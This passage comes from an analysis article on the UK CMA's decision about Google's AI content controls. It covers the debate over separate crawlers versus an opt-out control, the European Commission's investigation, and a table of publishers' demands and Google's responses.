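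Google called separation an extreme structural remedy that would be expensive, disrupt search and bring users no tangible benefit. Microsoft, which runs a rival search engine, agreed that it would be disproportionate. But the Association of Online Publishers pointed out that Microsoft and OpenAI already operate separate crawlers. DMG Media and Guardian Media Group said that a second Google crawler would add little to the load on their servers.

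The CMA decided that the two remedies would be about equally effective and that separation would cost much more. A small cost per website becomes large across Google's whole index. Google runs other crawlers, but together they accounted for less than 8% of all web crawling in May 2025, compared with about half for Googlebot.

The CMA also argued that Google would still need monitoring if it used separate crawlers for search and AI, because it could pass pages collected by the search crawler to an AI system internally. This is a good reason to doubt that two crawlers would guarantee compliance. But separate crawlers would at least give publishers some evidence in their own server records, whereas publishers that use the control have to rely on Google and the CMA.

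### The European Commission's investigation

In 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Google's use of online content for AI breaks competition law. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the Independent Publishers Alliance had complained to the Commission that AI Overviews "have caused, and continue to cause, significant harm to publishers". The alliance also objected that most publishers couldn't keep their content out of AI Overviews without disappearing from Google Search.

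Google's new control largely addresses the second complaint, if it works as described in the EU, but does nothing about the readers and revenue publishers say they have already lost. Unlike the CMA, the Commission would have to prove an infringement, but its decision could bind Google in countries the UK rule doesn't cover.

The case was still open when the CMA published its decision in June, and the CMA said it would take account of developments abroad. Forrest worries that Google could cite the British opt-out in Brussels as proof that tougher rules are unnecessary. In the US, Kint is looking to the courts, where the publisher Penske is suing Google.

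### Which demands could clearer links meet?

Most of what publishers want from Google has little to do with how its links look.

| Demand | Some of those making it | Google's reply | Could clearer links meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send readers on to the original page | Ekstra Bladet | It has added more links to AI answers | Partly |
| Separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode | DMG Media, PPA | Search is one integrated product | No |
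| Separate controls for training and grounding | BBC, Financial Times, Guardian Media Group | Publishers could keep the traffic and refuse the training that makes AI products possible | No |
| Ask permission before using content for AI | DMG Media | The UK rule already risks restricting Google more than its AI rivals | No |
| Separate crawlers | BBC, European Publishers Council | Too costly and disruptive | No |
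| Payment | DMG Media, Which? | It has voluntary partnerships | No |

The CMA accepted that separate switches could be effective, but thought they might be more burdensome and would make the controls too complicated. Eilidh Wilson of the PPA still objected in November that publishers must leave "all these different features, or none of them". Dicker fears that Google will one day add all of Discover to the same switch, which would make leaving unthinkable for the many publishers that depend on Discover.

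Google has chosen an opt-out system, so a publisher that does nothing stays included, although the rule also allows opt-in. Will Hayter of the CMA said the argument between the two was overblown because Google could comply either way.

Clearer links could help most with the first demand. Thomas Lue Lytzen of Ekstra Bladet, a Danish news publisher, wanted assurance that readers would reach the original source instead of consuming its content on Google. An inline link makes the source easier to reach for readers who want to visit it, but Dicker objects that many won't want to. Dicker argues that a link inside or beneath a 500-word answer that replaces the article is worth far less than one attached to a short snippet, which leaves the reader with a reason to click.
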